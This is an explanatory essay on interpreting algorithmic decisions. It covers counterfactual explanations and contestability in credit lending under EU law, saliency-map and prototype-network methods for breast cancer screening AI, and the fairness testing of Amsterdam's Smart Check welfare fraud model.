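None of these laws requires a developer to choose an interpretable model. The GDPR and the directive concern what the applicant receives, and a company can say how different data would have changed the result for any model it can run. Article 13 of the AI Act, one of the postponed duties, comes closest to a design rule. It requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Górski treats this as a matter between companies that does not directly affect consumers.

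The words "actually applied" nevertheless give developers some reason to prefer an interpretable model. If a surrogate matches an opaque model for most applicants, the rest would still receive an explanation of a procedure that the company did not use for them. A lender that takes its reasons directly from a points score avoids that risk. The CFPB's withdrawn circular gave American lenders a similar reason.

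Górski cites research in which banks tended to prefer simpler models that were accurate enough. But the banks valued readability mainly for their own developers, and customers may still not understand a model that a developer can read.

### Counterfactual explanations

The CJEU's suggestion about varied data closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to differ in a person's data for the decision to differ. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method in 2017 with the GDPR in mind. A program looks for the smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval:

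minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < t

Here x is the applicant's record, x′ is an altered copy, f is the predicted risk and t is the lender's cutoff. The distance d adds up the changes, usually after dividing each by a typical spread sⱼ for that feature:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| / sⱼ

Without the division, a change of €1,000 in income would count as a thousand times larger than one extra missed payment.

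If the model is smooth, the program can start at x and move in small steps that reduce

λ(f(x′) − target)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises a predicted risk that is far from the target, and the second penalises large changes to the record. The program raises λ until the decision flips. A tree ensemble's predictions change in jumps rather than smoothly, so the program has to try altered records, for example by setting one feature at a time to every value that occurs in the data. Either way, the lender only has to run the model, however complicated it is.

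The applicant in the first section shows how this works. She has 5 points on the five-line FICO score, a risk of 50.0%, and the lender rejects anyone at 40% or more. She needs to lose at least 2 points. Suppose the typical spreads are 10 accounts, 10 points of the external risk estimate and 5 months since the last inquiry. Three changes to a single feature would get her the loan:

| Change | New risk | Distance in spreads | Change relative to her own figure |
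|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory accounts: 10 to 13 | 32.0% | 0.3 | 30% |
| External risk estimate: 74 to 80 | 24.4% | 0.6 | 8% |
| Last inquiry: 5 months ago to no date recorded (coded −8) | 32.0% | 2.6 | 260% |

All three answers are correct. The lender approves many different kinds of record, so an applicant can go from refused to approved in more than one way, including by changing two features at once. The optimisation picks one answer based on how it measures distance. For this applicant, the smallest change is three more accounts if distance is scaled by each feature's spread, and a better risk estimate if it is scaled by her own figures.

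The lender also decides which features the program may change. The lender would surely exclude the missing inquiry date, since nobody should advise a customer to lose part of her credit file, but that answer is the one that exposes a flaw in the score. Many programs also use shortcuts that find a close alternative rather than the closest, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Two lenders using the same model could therefore give the same applicant different but truthful advice.

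A counterfactual changes some entries in the applicant's record and holds the rest fixed, but the steps she takes to follow it can change other entries too. Opening three accounts would normally lead to new credit inquiries. If she reapplied in the same month, her last inquiry would be 0 months old, which would add 2 points and take her back to 5. She would be refused again despite following the advice exactly. With the table, she could see that she should wait a month before reapplying.

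### Recourse and contestation

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse from contestation by what the applicant believes. An applicant who wants recourse accepts that she would probably not have repaid, and looks for a change that would make her both eligible for credit and able to repay it. An applicant who contests the refusal maintains that she would have repaid.

They then ask what it means for a refusal to be wrong. Let p(x) be the true probability that an applicant with features x repays, and let τ be the probability above which the lender has decided to lend. By its own standard, the lender should approve her if p(x) > τ. But it has only its model's estimate p̂ and a record x̃ that may contain mistakes, so it approves her if p̂(x̃) > τ.

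Suppose the lender wants at least a 60% chance of repayment. People with the applicant's true features repay 70% of the time, but the model gives her a 55% chance, so the lender refuses her. The refusal is wrong by the lender's own standard, whether or not she would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a refusal epistemically contestable, meaning that the lender has drawn the wrong conclusion from the facts.

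A refusal can follow correctly from the facts about an applicant and still be a mistake. If only 50% of people like her repay, the lender is right to refuse by its own standard, but half of those people would have repaid. If she is one of them, she can contest the refusal on moral grounds because the lender misjudged her. She has the better moral claim but is unlikely to be able to prove it, since nobody can observe a repayment that has not happened.

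Basing the argument on the lender's own standard is practical because most disputes never reach a court, and an applicant is more likely to persuade a lender that it has broken its own rules than that the rules are unjust. But she may well want to challenge the rules themselves, since a lender could follow them perfectly and still discriminate. The definitions deliberately exclude such cases.

### A refusal over 38 marks

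Supporters of post-hoc explanation often say that it enables people to contest decisions, because an applicant who sees that an explanation conflicts with common sense has found an error. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea on 1,000 German loan records. They trained a deep decision tree and computed the closest counterfactual for every applicant it rejected. One of these applicants had asked for 1,344 marks, and the tree would have approved a larger request of 1,382 marks.

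Nobody would defend a rule that refuses someone a loan but would grant her a slightly bigger one. LIME, run on the same applicant, also showed that a larger request improved her chances. But the conflict shows only that the tree is wrong about at least one of two nearly identical applicants, and the mistake could be the approval rather than the refusal.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove the point with a small invented model. The true chance of repayment rises steadily from 0% to 100%. The model doubles the chance for everyone below 50%, and the lender approves anyone whom the model puts above 50%. Two close neighbours then come out like this:

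| | True chance | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20% | 40% | refuse | refuse |
| Her counterfactual | 26% | 52% | approve | refuse |

The applicant could rightly complain that the model treats a similar person differently. If the lender investigated, it would stop lending to that person and still refuse the applicant.

Anchors have the same limit, and LIME shows even less. If LIME fits the model closely enough and shows the predicted chance of repayment falling when it should rise, some nearby estimate must be off, but every nearby decision could still be right. All these results assume that the applicant's common sense is correct, which it may not be. For example, a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old are almost the same age, but only the 18-year-old can legally sign a loan contract.

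The 38 marks are still a reason to distrust the model. The tree classified 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in 70%. The model was deliberately poor, but a lender that received such a complaint about a real one should test it again. The applicant could get the loan by asking for another 38 marks, which would not make her any more likely to repay it.

An interpretable model does not completely remove this difficulty. The FICO score's odd treatment of missing inquiry dates has nothing to do with why the applicant was refused, and she can tell this from the table. She can cross out any line she objects to and work out whether her result would change.

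### Three kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues then identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing the decision itself: conflicting predictions from equally good models, mistakes in the record, and facts that were not among the model's inputs.

Equally good models can disagree about the same person, which is the predictive multiplicity already seen in the rule lists for defendants. Suppose a lender trains 100 models in the same way, changing only choices such as the random seed, and 70 would refuse the applicant while 30 would approve her. If she ought to be approved, 70% of the models are wrong about her, and if she ought to be refused, 30% are. So a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares.

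The smaller share can never exceed 50%, so the bound alone cannot show that a refusal is probably wrong. The bound would still be 30% if 70 of the 100 models had approved her instead of 30, although she would then have a much better complaint. It works best as a reason for a person to look at the case again. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell applicants how much the models disagree about them, which means training and checking many models instead of one.

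The most familiar ground for challenging a refusal is a mistake in the record. A credit file may list the same debt twice or include a court judgment against someone with the same name. The applicant must show both that the record is wrong and that the correct data would have changed the result. Eric Loomis could have corrected his answers, but he could not have shown that the corrections would have made a difference. Freiesleben and colleagues would give people "what-if" access, letting them run the model on a limited number of records with corrected values. If the model approves the corrected record, the lender can keep the refusal only by doubting its own model.

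Freiesleben and colleagues call the third kind overruling evidence. It consists of facts about the person that were not among the model's features. A student whom a detection program accuses of cheating might produce early drafts and handwritten notes. An applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. They prove that a decision-maker who uses extra facts in the best possible way makes no more mistakes on average than one who ignores them.

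Real lenders cannot make the best possible use of every fact. The model has no column for a new employment contract, so an employee has to judge how much it changes the chance of repayment, and the applicant has to argue her case. People who argue well or keep their papers in order will do better. A lender can also lose money by believing a convincing story. The proof supports letting people submit evidence, but it doesn't show that staff will weigh it well.

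None of this evidence requires anyone to read the model. A lender can count disagreements, correct records and hear new facts with an opaque ensemble as well as with a points score. But a readable model makes the last two easier. With the points table, the applicant can see which items in her file are worth checking and whether the lender has already counted the fact she wants to add. She can also test what-if changes at home without the lender's permission.

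### Whether the law already grants this evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people all three kinds of evidence. The right to express a point of view should let them submit new facts. A right to an explanation could include access to test what-if cases and a report of how far equally good models disagree. They also cite Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, under which companies should correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors.

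This reading is attractive but ambitious. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself. In CK's case, the CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the applicant how different data would have changed the result, and it did not mention competing models. This could be almost as useful as what-if access if the applicant chooses which data to vary. If the company chooses, she gets an ordinary counterfactual, which Freiesleben and colleagues consider too weak a basis for contesting a refusal.

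The obvious objection is the cost of training several models, answering queries and reading submissions. Many queries could also reveal how a secret model works. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a company that cannot support challenges to a decision should perhaps not automate it. That seems fair for a mortgage, but for a €10 phone contract, a careful review could cost more than the company would earn from the customer in a year, so it might prefer to refuse her or demand a deposit.

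They also assume that both sides want an accurate decision. A bank loses interest income when it turns away a good borrower, so it has some reason to listen, but a credit bureau earns its fee whether or not the loan goes ahead. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence, or mediate, when the two sides want different things.

### Justifying a decision instead of tracing it

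Górski thinks the whole approach is wrong for consumers because they need a justification rather than a technical explanation. A technical explanation traces how a system arrived at its output, while a justification gives reasons why the decision is right, based on the facts of the case, the law and the contract. People expect a judge to give a reasoned judgment, not to describe the brain activity behind it. A judge who relies on an expert must do more than report the expert's conclusion, and Górski would ask the same of a bank that relies on a credit bureau.

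Research that Górski describes supports part of this. Lawyers received the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP, with the most influential passages of a text highlighted, and did not know how to interpret it. They were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. A rejected borrower is unlikely to turn such output into an argument if a lawyer cannot.

A useful justification would follow the European guidelines on automated decisions. Under these, companies should state which categories of data they used, why those data are pertinent, how they built the profile and how they used it in the decision. The lender would have to explain to the FICO applicant why having only 10 satisfactory accounts is a fair reason to doubt that she will repay. The American notice does not have to include this explanation, but with it she could dispute the lender's reasoning even if the arithmetic is correct.

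But a justification can be persuasive and false. A bank could let an opaque model reject someone because of her postcode, then write her a plausible letter about her short credit history. That history might even be a good reason to refuse her, even if it wasn't the reason she was refused. The CJEU rules this out by requiring an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". To check compliance, someone has to compare the letter with what the model did, which takes the kind of technical explanation that Górski would keep out of letters to customers.

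Górski accepts that engineers can use these methods to find bugs and biases, and lists auditors and internal oversight boards among the people who need their own explanations. An auditor can run SHAP on 10,000 refusals, look for a feature that drives many of them but never appears in the letters, and rerun the model to check. An applicant would see only her own letter, in which a short credit history looks like a good reason to refuse her.

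## Breast cancer screening: when the most accurate model is opaque

The case for an opaque model is much stronger in breast cancer screening than in lending. A lender can often replace an opaque model with a points score and lose little accuracy, because credit records consist of a few dozen features that are already meaningful. A mammogram, the X-ray image doctors use to look for breast cancer, consists of about a million brightness values. The ICO also advises developers to give performance a lot of weight when they work with safety-critical physical data like these.

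### The Swedish trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that routine or to one that included Transpara, a commercial program built on a neural network. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

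*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier safety analysis, explains how the radiologists used the program. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they read the images first unaided and then with marks on the areas that the program rated suspicious. They were told to recall the 1% of women with the highest risk for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false, but a radiologist made every decision.

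| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be more dangerous, so the team made them the main outcome. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the drop may be due to chance. The team aimed to show only that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result met that test.

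The improvement in detection is more certain, but its benefit is harder to judge. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Some of the other extra cancers would have been found at a later screening, and finding them sooner may well help, but others might never have caused harm. The paper's expert panel thinks the benefit is genuine because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. In the first 80,000 women, however, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were still in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue.

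The program also cut the number of readings by 44%, which matters in countries short of radiologists. *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases whilst cutting radiologist workload* (Pickover, 2026) reports a smaller gain from a British trial, which found that AI could increase detection by 10.4%.

This is far better evidence than anything lenders or courts have offered for their models. But the Swedish team compared radiologists who used an opaque program with radiologists who used none. No group used an interpretable program, so the trial cannot show that the improvement depended on opacity.

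### Why pixels resist rules and curves

*Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2024) trained on mammograms resized to 1,536 by 768 pixels, which gives 1,179,648 features. A rule list would need conditions such as "the pixel in row 400, column 212 is brighter than 0.7". Such a condition isn't evidence of cancer, because a white spot can be a tumour, a calcium deposit or dense healthy tissue, depending on what surrounds it. The spot also falls on different pixels if the woman stands a centimetre further to the left.

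An additive model does no better. If a tumour can appear anywhere, the best curve is about the same for every pixel, so the score depends only on how many pixels have each brightness. Shuffling the pixels into random static would not change it. Adding curves for pairs of features helped with pneumonia, but a mammogram of this size has about 700 billion pairs of pixels, and the ragged edge of a tumour involves hundreds of pixels at once.

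Transpara is a convolutional neural network, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Such a network learns small filters, often three pixels square, and slides each one across the whole image, so it responds to a pattern wherever it appears. Filters in the first layer typically pick out edges and spots. Later layers apply further filters to the results and pick out larger shapes. Every step is simple arithmetic, but the network usually has millions of weights, and hardly any correspond to something a radiologist could name.

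A radiologist could instead record a few features of each lump, such as its shape and the sharpness of its edge, and a points score could use those features. The score would miss anything the radiologist missed, and the trial suggests that radiologists working without AI miss a good deal.

### Three ways to draw a heat map

Post-hoc explanations of image models usually take the form of a heat map, which colours the pixels that most affected the result. The simplest one applies sensitivity analysis to every pixel. If S is the model's score for cancer and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the map shows the gradient

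∂S/∂xᵢ

This is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel alone gets slightly brighter. A tiny invented network with three pixels shows how it works:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₃ − x₁)

S = 4h₁ + 2h₂

Suppose the pixels have brightnesses of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Then h₁ is 0.7, h₂ is 0 and the score is 2.8. Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises h₁ by 0.01 and the score by 0.04, so its gradient is 4. The second pixel's gradient is −4, and the third's is 0 because x₃ − x₁ is well below zero, so a tiny change leaves h₂ at 0. Brightening the third pixel raises the score only once it is brighter than the first.

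Occlusion makes large changes to the image. The analyst covers part of it with a plain patch, reruns the model, notes how much the score changes, and then moves the patch. The shade of the patch can reverse the result. Covering the second pixel with black raises the score by 0.8, but using a mid-grey of 0.5 lowers it by 1.2. Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, also objects that filling part of a scan with preset values produces an implausible image, much as shuffling a column produces impossible borrowers. Murtaza instead suggests generating a realistic version of the scan that belongs to another class, such as healthy, and showing the difference.

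Layer-wise relevance propagation takes the final score and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time, in proportion to what each unit contributed. In the example, all 2.8 points go to h₁, because h₂ contributed nothing. Since h₁ was 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, the first pixel receives 2.8 × 0.9/0.7 = 3.6 and the second receives 2.8 × (−0.2)/0.7 = −0.8. The three methods give:

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient | Fall in score when blacked out | Relevance |
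|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 4 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The relevance of each pixel equals its brightness times its gradient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that a common version of relevance propagation always gives this product in networks built like the example, with no constant terms.

Many medical studies use a coarser method called Grad-CAM. The last convolutional layer produces small grids, each showing where one filter responded. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the model's score with respect to that grid's values, adds the weighted grids together and keeps the positive values. Software then enlarges the result and lays it over the original image as a smooth coloured blob.

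### Scrambling the network

If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when someone erases that learning. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on networks that classified photographs, handwritten digits and clothing. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back, and redrew the maps after each step.

The plain gradient maps and the Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed the same even when every weight was random. In maps made by multiplying each pixel's gradient by its brightness, the positive and negative areas soon became unrelated to those in the original maps, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized. The outline came from the brightness values in the photograph.

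Relevance propagation has the same weakness wherever it reduces to that product. A radiologist who saw the outline of a lump in such a map could easily think the program had recognised the lump. Adebayo and colleagues produced very similar pictures with an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their training images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits. They point out that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

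*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results depend on the images. Its experiments used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and their maps looked different when the network's weights were random. A hospital would therefore have to repeat the test on its own scans before trusting a method.

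### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

A map can pass the scrambling test and still highlight the wrong place. *Deep Mining Generation of Lung Cancer Malignancy Models from Chest X-ray Images* compared Grad-CAM maps with boxes a radiologist had drawn around the disease. The agreement was good overall, but the comparison used a selection of examples, and two of the three set-ups did relatively badly on nodules (small round spots).

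For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays. In 95, the highlighted area at least partly matched the expected abnormality, and in nine the network had visibly responded to an artefact, something in the image that is neither anatomy nor disease. All 100 maps came from correct predictions, so the review does not show what a doctor would see when the network is wrong.

In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) made a stricter comparison on mammograms. They took the 5% of pixels that a map highlighted most strongly and calculated what share lay inside the lesion. For Grad-CAM on an opaque network, the share was 45%, even though the images were close crops around the lesion. Either the map was a poor guide to the network, or the network was using the surrounding tissue, perhaps because breast density indicates a woman's age. Barnett and colleagues believe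 the network was using misleading information of this kind. The map alone cannot show which explanation is right, and a map that falls neatly on the tumour is just as ambiguous.

Even a faithful map shows where the model responds but not why. Barnett and colleagues compare it to highlighting a vase in a photograph, which helps explain why a program detected a vase but not why it classified the vase as Roman. A radiologist can usually see the lump already. She needs to know whether its edge is smooth, which suggests that it is harmless, or has fine spikes running into the surrounding tissue, which suggests cancer. The same red area on the map could mean that the program responded to the spikes, the size or the brightness. She also can't use the map to draw certain conclusions about the next patient, because the gradient for one image is uninformative about another unless there is a known limit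 on how quickly the gradient can change.

### Prototype networks

Barnett's team, which included Rudin, built a network that gives its reasons as comparisons with earlier patients. It adapts ProtoPNet, a design from *This Looks Like That* (2018) that identifies birds by matching parts of a photograph to parts of its training photographs. IAIA-BL works in five steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the area around a lump into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and describe each cell with 512 numbers.
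2. The network compares every cell with 11 stored prototypes. Each prototype is the description of one cell from a training image: four show smooth edges, three blurred edges and four spiked edges.
3. If d is the squared distance between two descriptions, their similarity is ln((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. With ε at 0.0001, a distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4 and a distance of 5 gives 0.18.
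4. For each prototype, the network averages the nine highest similarities, and a weighted sum of these averages gives a score for each type of edge.
5. A linear formula turns the three edge scores into a risk of cancer, with weights of −16 for smooth, −10 for blurred and +6 for spiked.

A radiologist sees the patient's lump next to the earlier lumps it supposedly resembles, with the points for each match, and can reject a comparison that looks wrong. This is more useful to her than a probability alone. Guidelines already recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of being cancer, so she would recommend one whether the probability was 5% or 95%.

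IAIA-BL classified the edges of lumps with an AUC of 0.951 on 78 test images, compared with 0.947 for a similar opaque network. In predicting cancer, the AUC was 0.84 for IAIA-BL, 0.87 for the opaque network and 0.91 for radiologists, but none of these differences is reliable because the comparison used only 75 images. The team also excluded 620 of its 1,136 images because the edge was hidden or of a rare type, so the network has not been tested on many of the lumps found in clinics.

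Pathak and colleagues compared three opaque networks with three other prototype networks on public collections of mammograms. The best AUC of each kind was:

| Dataset | Opaque | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| CBIS-DDSM | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| VinDr-Mammo (Vietnam) | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| CMMD (China) | 0.84 | 0.86 |

So prototype networks give up little accuracy on research data, if any. Neither team has tested whether they help radiologists at work.

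The first version of IAIA-BL is a good argument for being able to inspect how a model reaches its predictions. It was a plain ProtoPNet with high accuracy on images kept out of training, but the parts of the images it matched had no medical relevance. A radiologist then marked the important pixels on 30 images, and the team retrained the network with a penalty for matching anything else. After retraining, 94% of its strongest matches fell inside the lesion, compared with 51% for the plain design. A high figure is unsurprising given the penalty, but the faulty version would have passed a test of accuracy alone.

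### Whether a prototype means what it seems to

People can check the comparisons and sums in a prototype network, but not the convolutional layers that produce the 512 numbers, so the network is only partly interpretable. Its explanations depend on whether its measure of similarity matches a radiologist's judgment.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that images the network treats as similar may not look similar to a person. They added noise too faint for people to see to pictures of birds. The network still named the right species, but it now matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before. In a second experiment, they trained networks on pictures of birds after applying heavy JPEG compression to the pictures of half the species. A compressed picture was then much more similar to the prototype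 than its uncompressed original, although the two looked alike. The networks had learned to use the traces of compression, and nothing in the displayed comparison revealed it. A hospital's scanner could leave similar traces. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a false match between two patches of grey tissue is much harder to notice than a head matched to a stomach.

Pathak and colleagues found problems in networks that no one had tampered with. Two of their three networks had 400 prototypes each, too many for anyone to review during a reading. Across the three networks, only 28% to 36% of the prototypes related to an abnormality. Others showed normal tissue, chest muscle or the black background, and several were near-duplicates. IAIA-BL has only 11 prototypes, but a successor, *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), reports that these often covered more than the edge of the lump, and sometimes the whole lump.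 The radiologist then has to guess which aspect of the lump the model used, as she would with a heat map.

One remedy in *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such networks, is to change one property of the image at a time, such as its colour, and check whether the prototype still matches. That would help, but it amounts to using sensitivity analysis to explain the network's own explanation.

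### Testing instead of explaining

If explanations of image models are this unreliable, doctors could stop relying on the explanations. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have never insisted on knowing why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors use both drugs because there is good evidence that they work. London adds that many medical theories have been convincing and wrong, so a convincing explanation can lead doctors to trust a bad treatment. On this view, a hospital should ask whether someone has tested the program properly on the task it will do.

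Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam similarly argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanation methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. A doctor has to guess what a highlighted area of an image means, and will tend to assume that the program used whatever she would have looked for. The three researchers recommend that developers and auditors use explanations to look for faults, and that doctors and patients rely instead on thorough validation, including at hospitals that did not supply the training data.

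The Swedish trial is close to what they ask for. It was also safe, because a radiologist still read every image. A trial in which hospitals acted on the 1990s pneumonia model's predictions would have sent asthmatics with pneumonia home.

### Groups that an average can hide

A program can work well on average and still work badly for one group. The Swedish results were consistent across ages and levels of breast density, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that in extremely dense breasts, radiologists found 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without it. But the team did not record race or ethnicity, as Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, noted in comments on the trial for Science Media Centre Spain (2026). Padmanabhan and colleagues cite research suggesting that an algorithm trained mostly on data from Western populations could perform poorly on under-represented groups.

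Suppose that 2% of the women with cancer belong to such a group, and that screening with AI finds 50% of their cancers instead of 80%. The overall detection rate would fall by 0.6 percentage points, which is within the trial's margin of error of about 4 points either way. The team would notice the problem only if it counted errors separately for each group, with enough women in each. This objection is therefore more about incomplete testing than about opacity.

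### New machines and new versions

London's comparison with drugs is weakest where conditions change. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a program's performance can depend on the machine that took the image. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a pneumonia-detection network that relied on artefacts specific to individual hospitals. The Swedish trial used one manufacturer's mammography machine, and its results may not hold for another manufacturer's.

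The program also changes between versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared version 1.7, which the trial used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Although this looks like an improvement, a hospital that buys the newer version is not buying exactly what the trial tested.

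A hospital could keep testing the program after installing it, but this would be slow because cancers are rare. At the trial's rates, a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would have about 80 cancers to learn from, including interval cancers. If screening went from finding 80% of them to finding 70%, the drop would be only about twice the standard error, and the clinic would have to wait up to two years for the interval cancers to appear. An engineer who saw heat maps highlighting a scanner's label could report the problem in the first week. Ghassemi and colleagues' position allows this use.

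### What a woman can agree to

Critics also object that a patient cannot give informed consent to a judgement that nobody can explain to her. Nobody can fully explain how lithium works either, but most people would accept that a patient can consent to taking it if she knows its benefits and risks. A woman invited for screening could likewise learn that a program sorts the images, that a radiologist reads every one, and how often the two together are wrong. In Sweden, the ethics authority waived written consent, but the invitation letter told women about the study, and they could opt out and have the standard reading.

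When radiologists recall a woman for more tests, nobody can fully explain to her why the program gave her a high score. But she can learn that about 28% of the women recalled with AI support turned out to have cancer, and further images or a biopsy will show whether she does, without relying on the program. If the radiologist and the program both miss a woman's cancer, she receives an all-clear and has no reason to ask for an explanation, so she depends entirely on how well the screening was tested beforehand.

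## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: transparent and still abandoned

Amsterdam's Smart Check model picked out welfare applications for investigation. City staff could read the model, unlike the program that had good test results in the Swedish hospitals, but the city dropped it because of its test results. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 and stopped a live pilot in November 2023.

Lighthouse Reports (an investigative newsroom), MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it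 ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### Why the city wanted a model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. The investigation may also delay her payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, told journalists that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

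Amsterdam intended Smart Check to replace the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people must repay benefits they should not have received.

Officials also knew what had gone wrong elsewhere. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents claiming childcare benefits. Over six years, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that was easy to read but unfair, with education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as crude risk factors.

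### Fifteen features

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, the kind of additive model that grew out of the pneumonia research, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's total assets, the number of addresses on file and whether the applicant had received benefits before. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department.

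*Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, lists the kinds of data the model used and the human checks that followed. One employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to rely too heavily on the model.

Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, warns that a very simple model may fit the majority well but a minority poorly. A short list of features can have the same effect if it leaves out a feature that matters mainly for one group.

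### What the Participation Council objected to

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city on welfare, did not approve it. Staff first presented the model to the council in late 2021.

According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council argued that treating someone's year of birth as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. The developers removed age and cut the number of features. Because the model was readable, people with no training in statistics could object to a particular line and get it changed.

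The council objected mainly to the project as a whole. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop, saying the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the council considered processing everyone's data disproportionate. Changing the model's curves could not resolve this objection. At that rate of fraud, the pilot's nearly 1,600 applications would have included about 48 fraudulent ones. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, said they had distrusted the model from the start.

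### One model, four measures of fairness

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers the same way, which few organisations do, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

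Whether a model is biased can depend on how one counts its mistakes. Lighthouse Reports gives these rates for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
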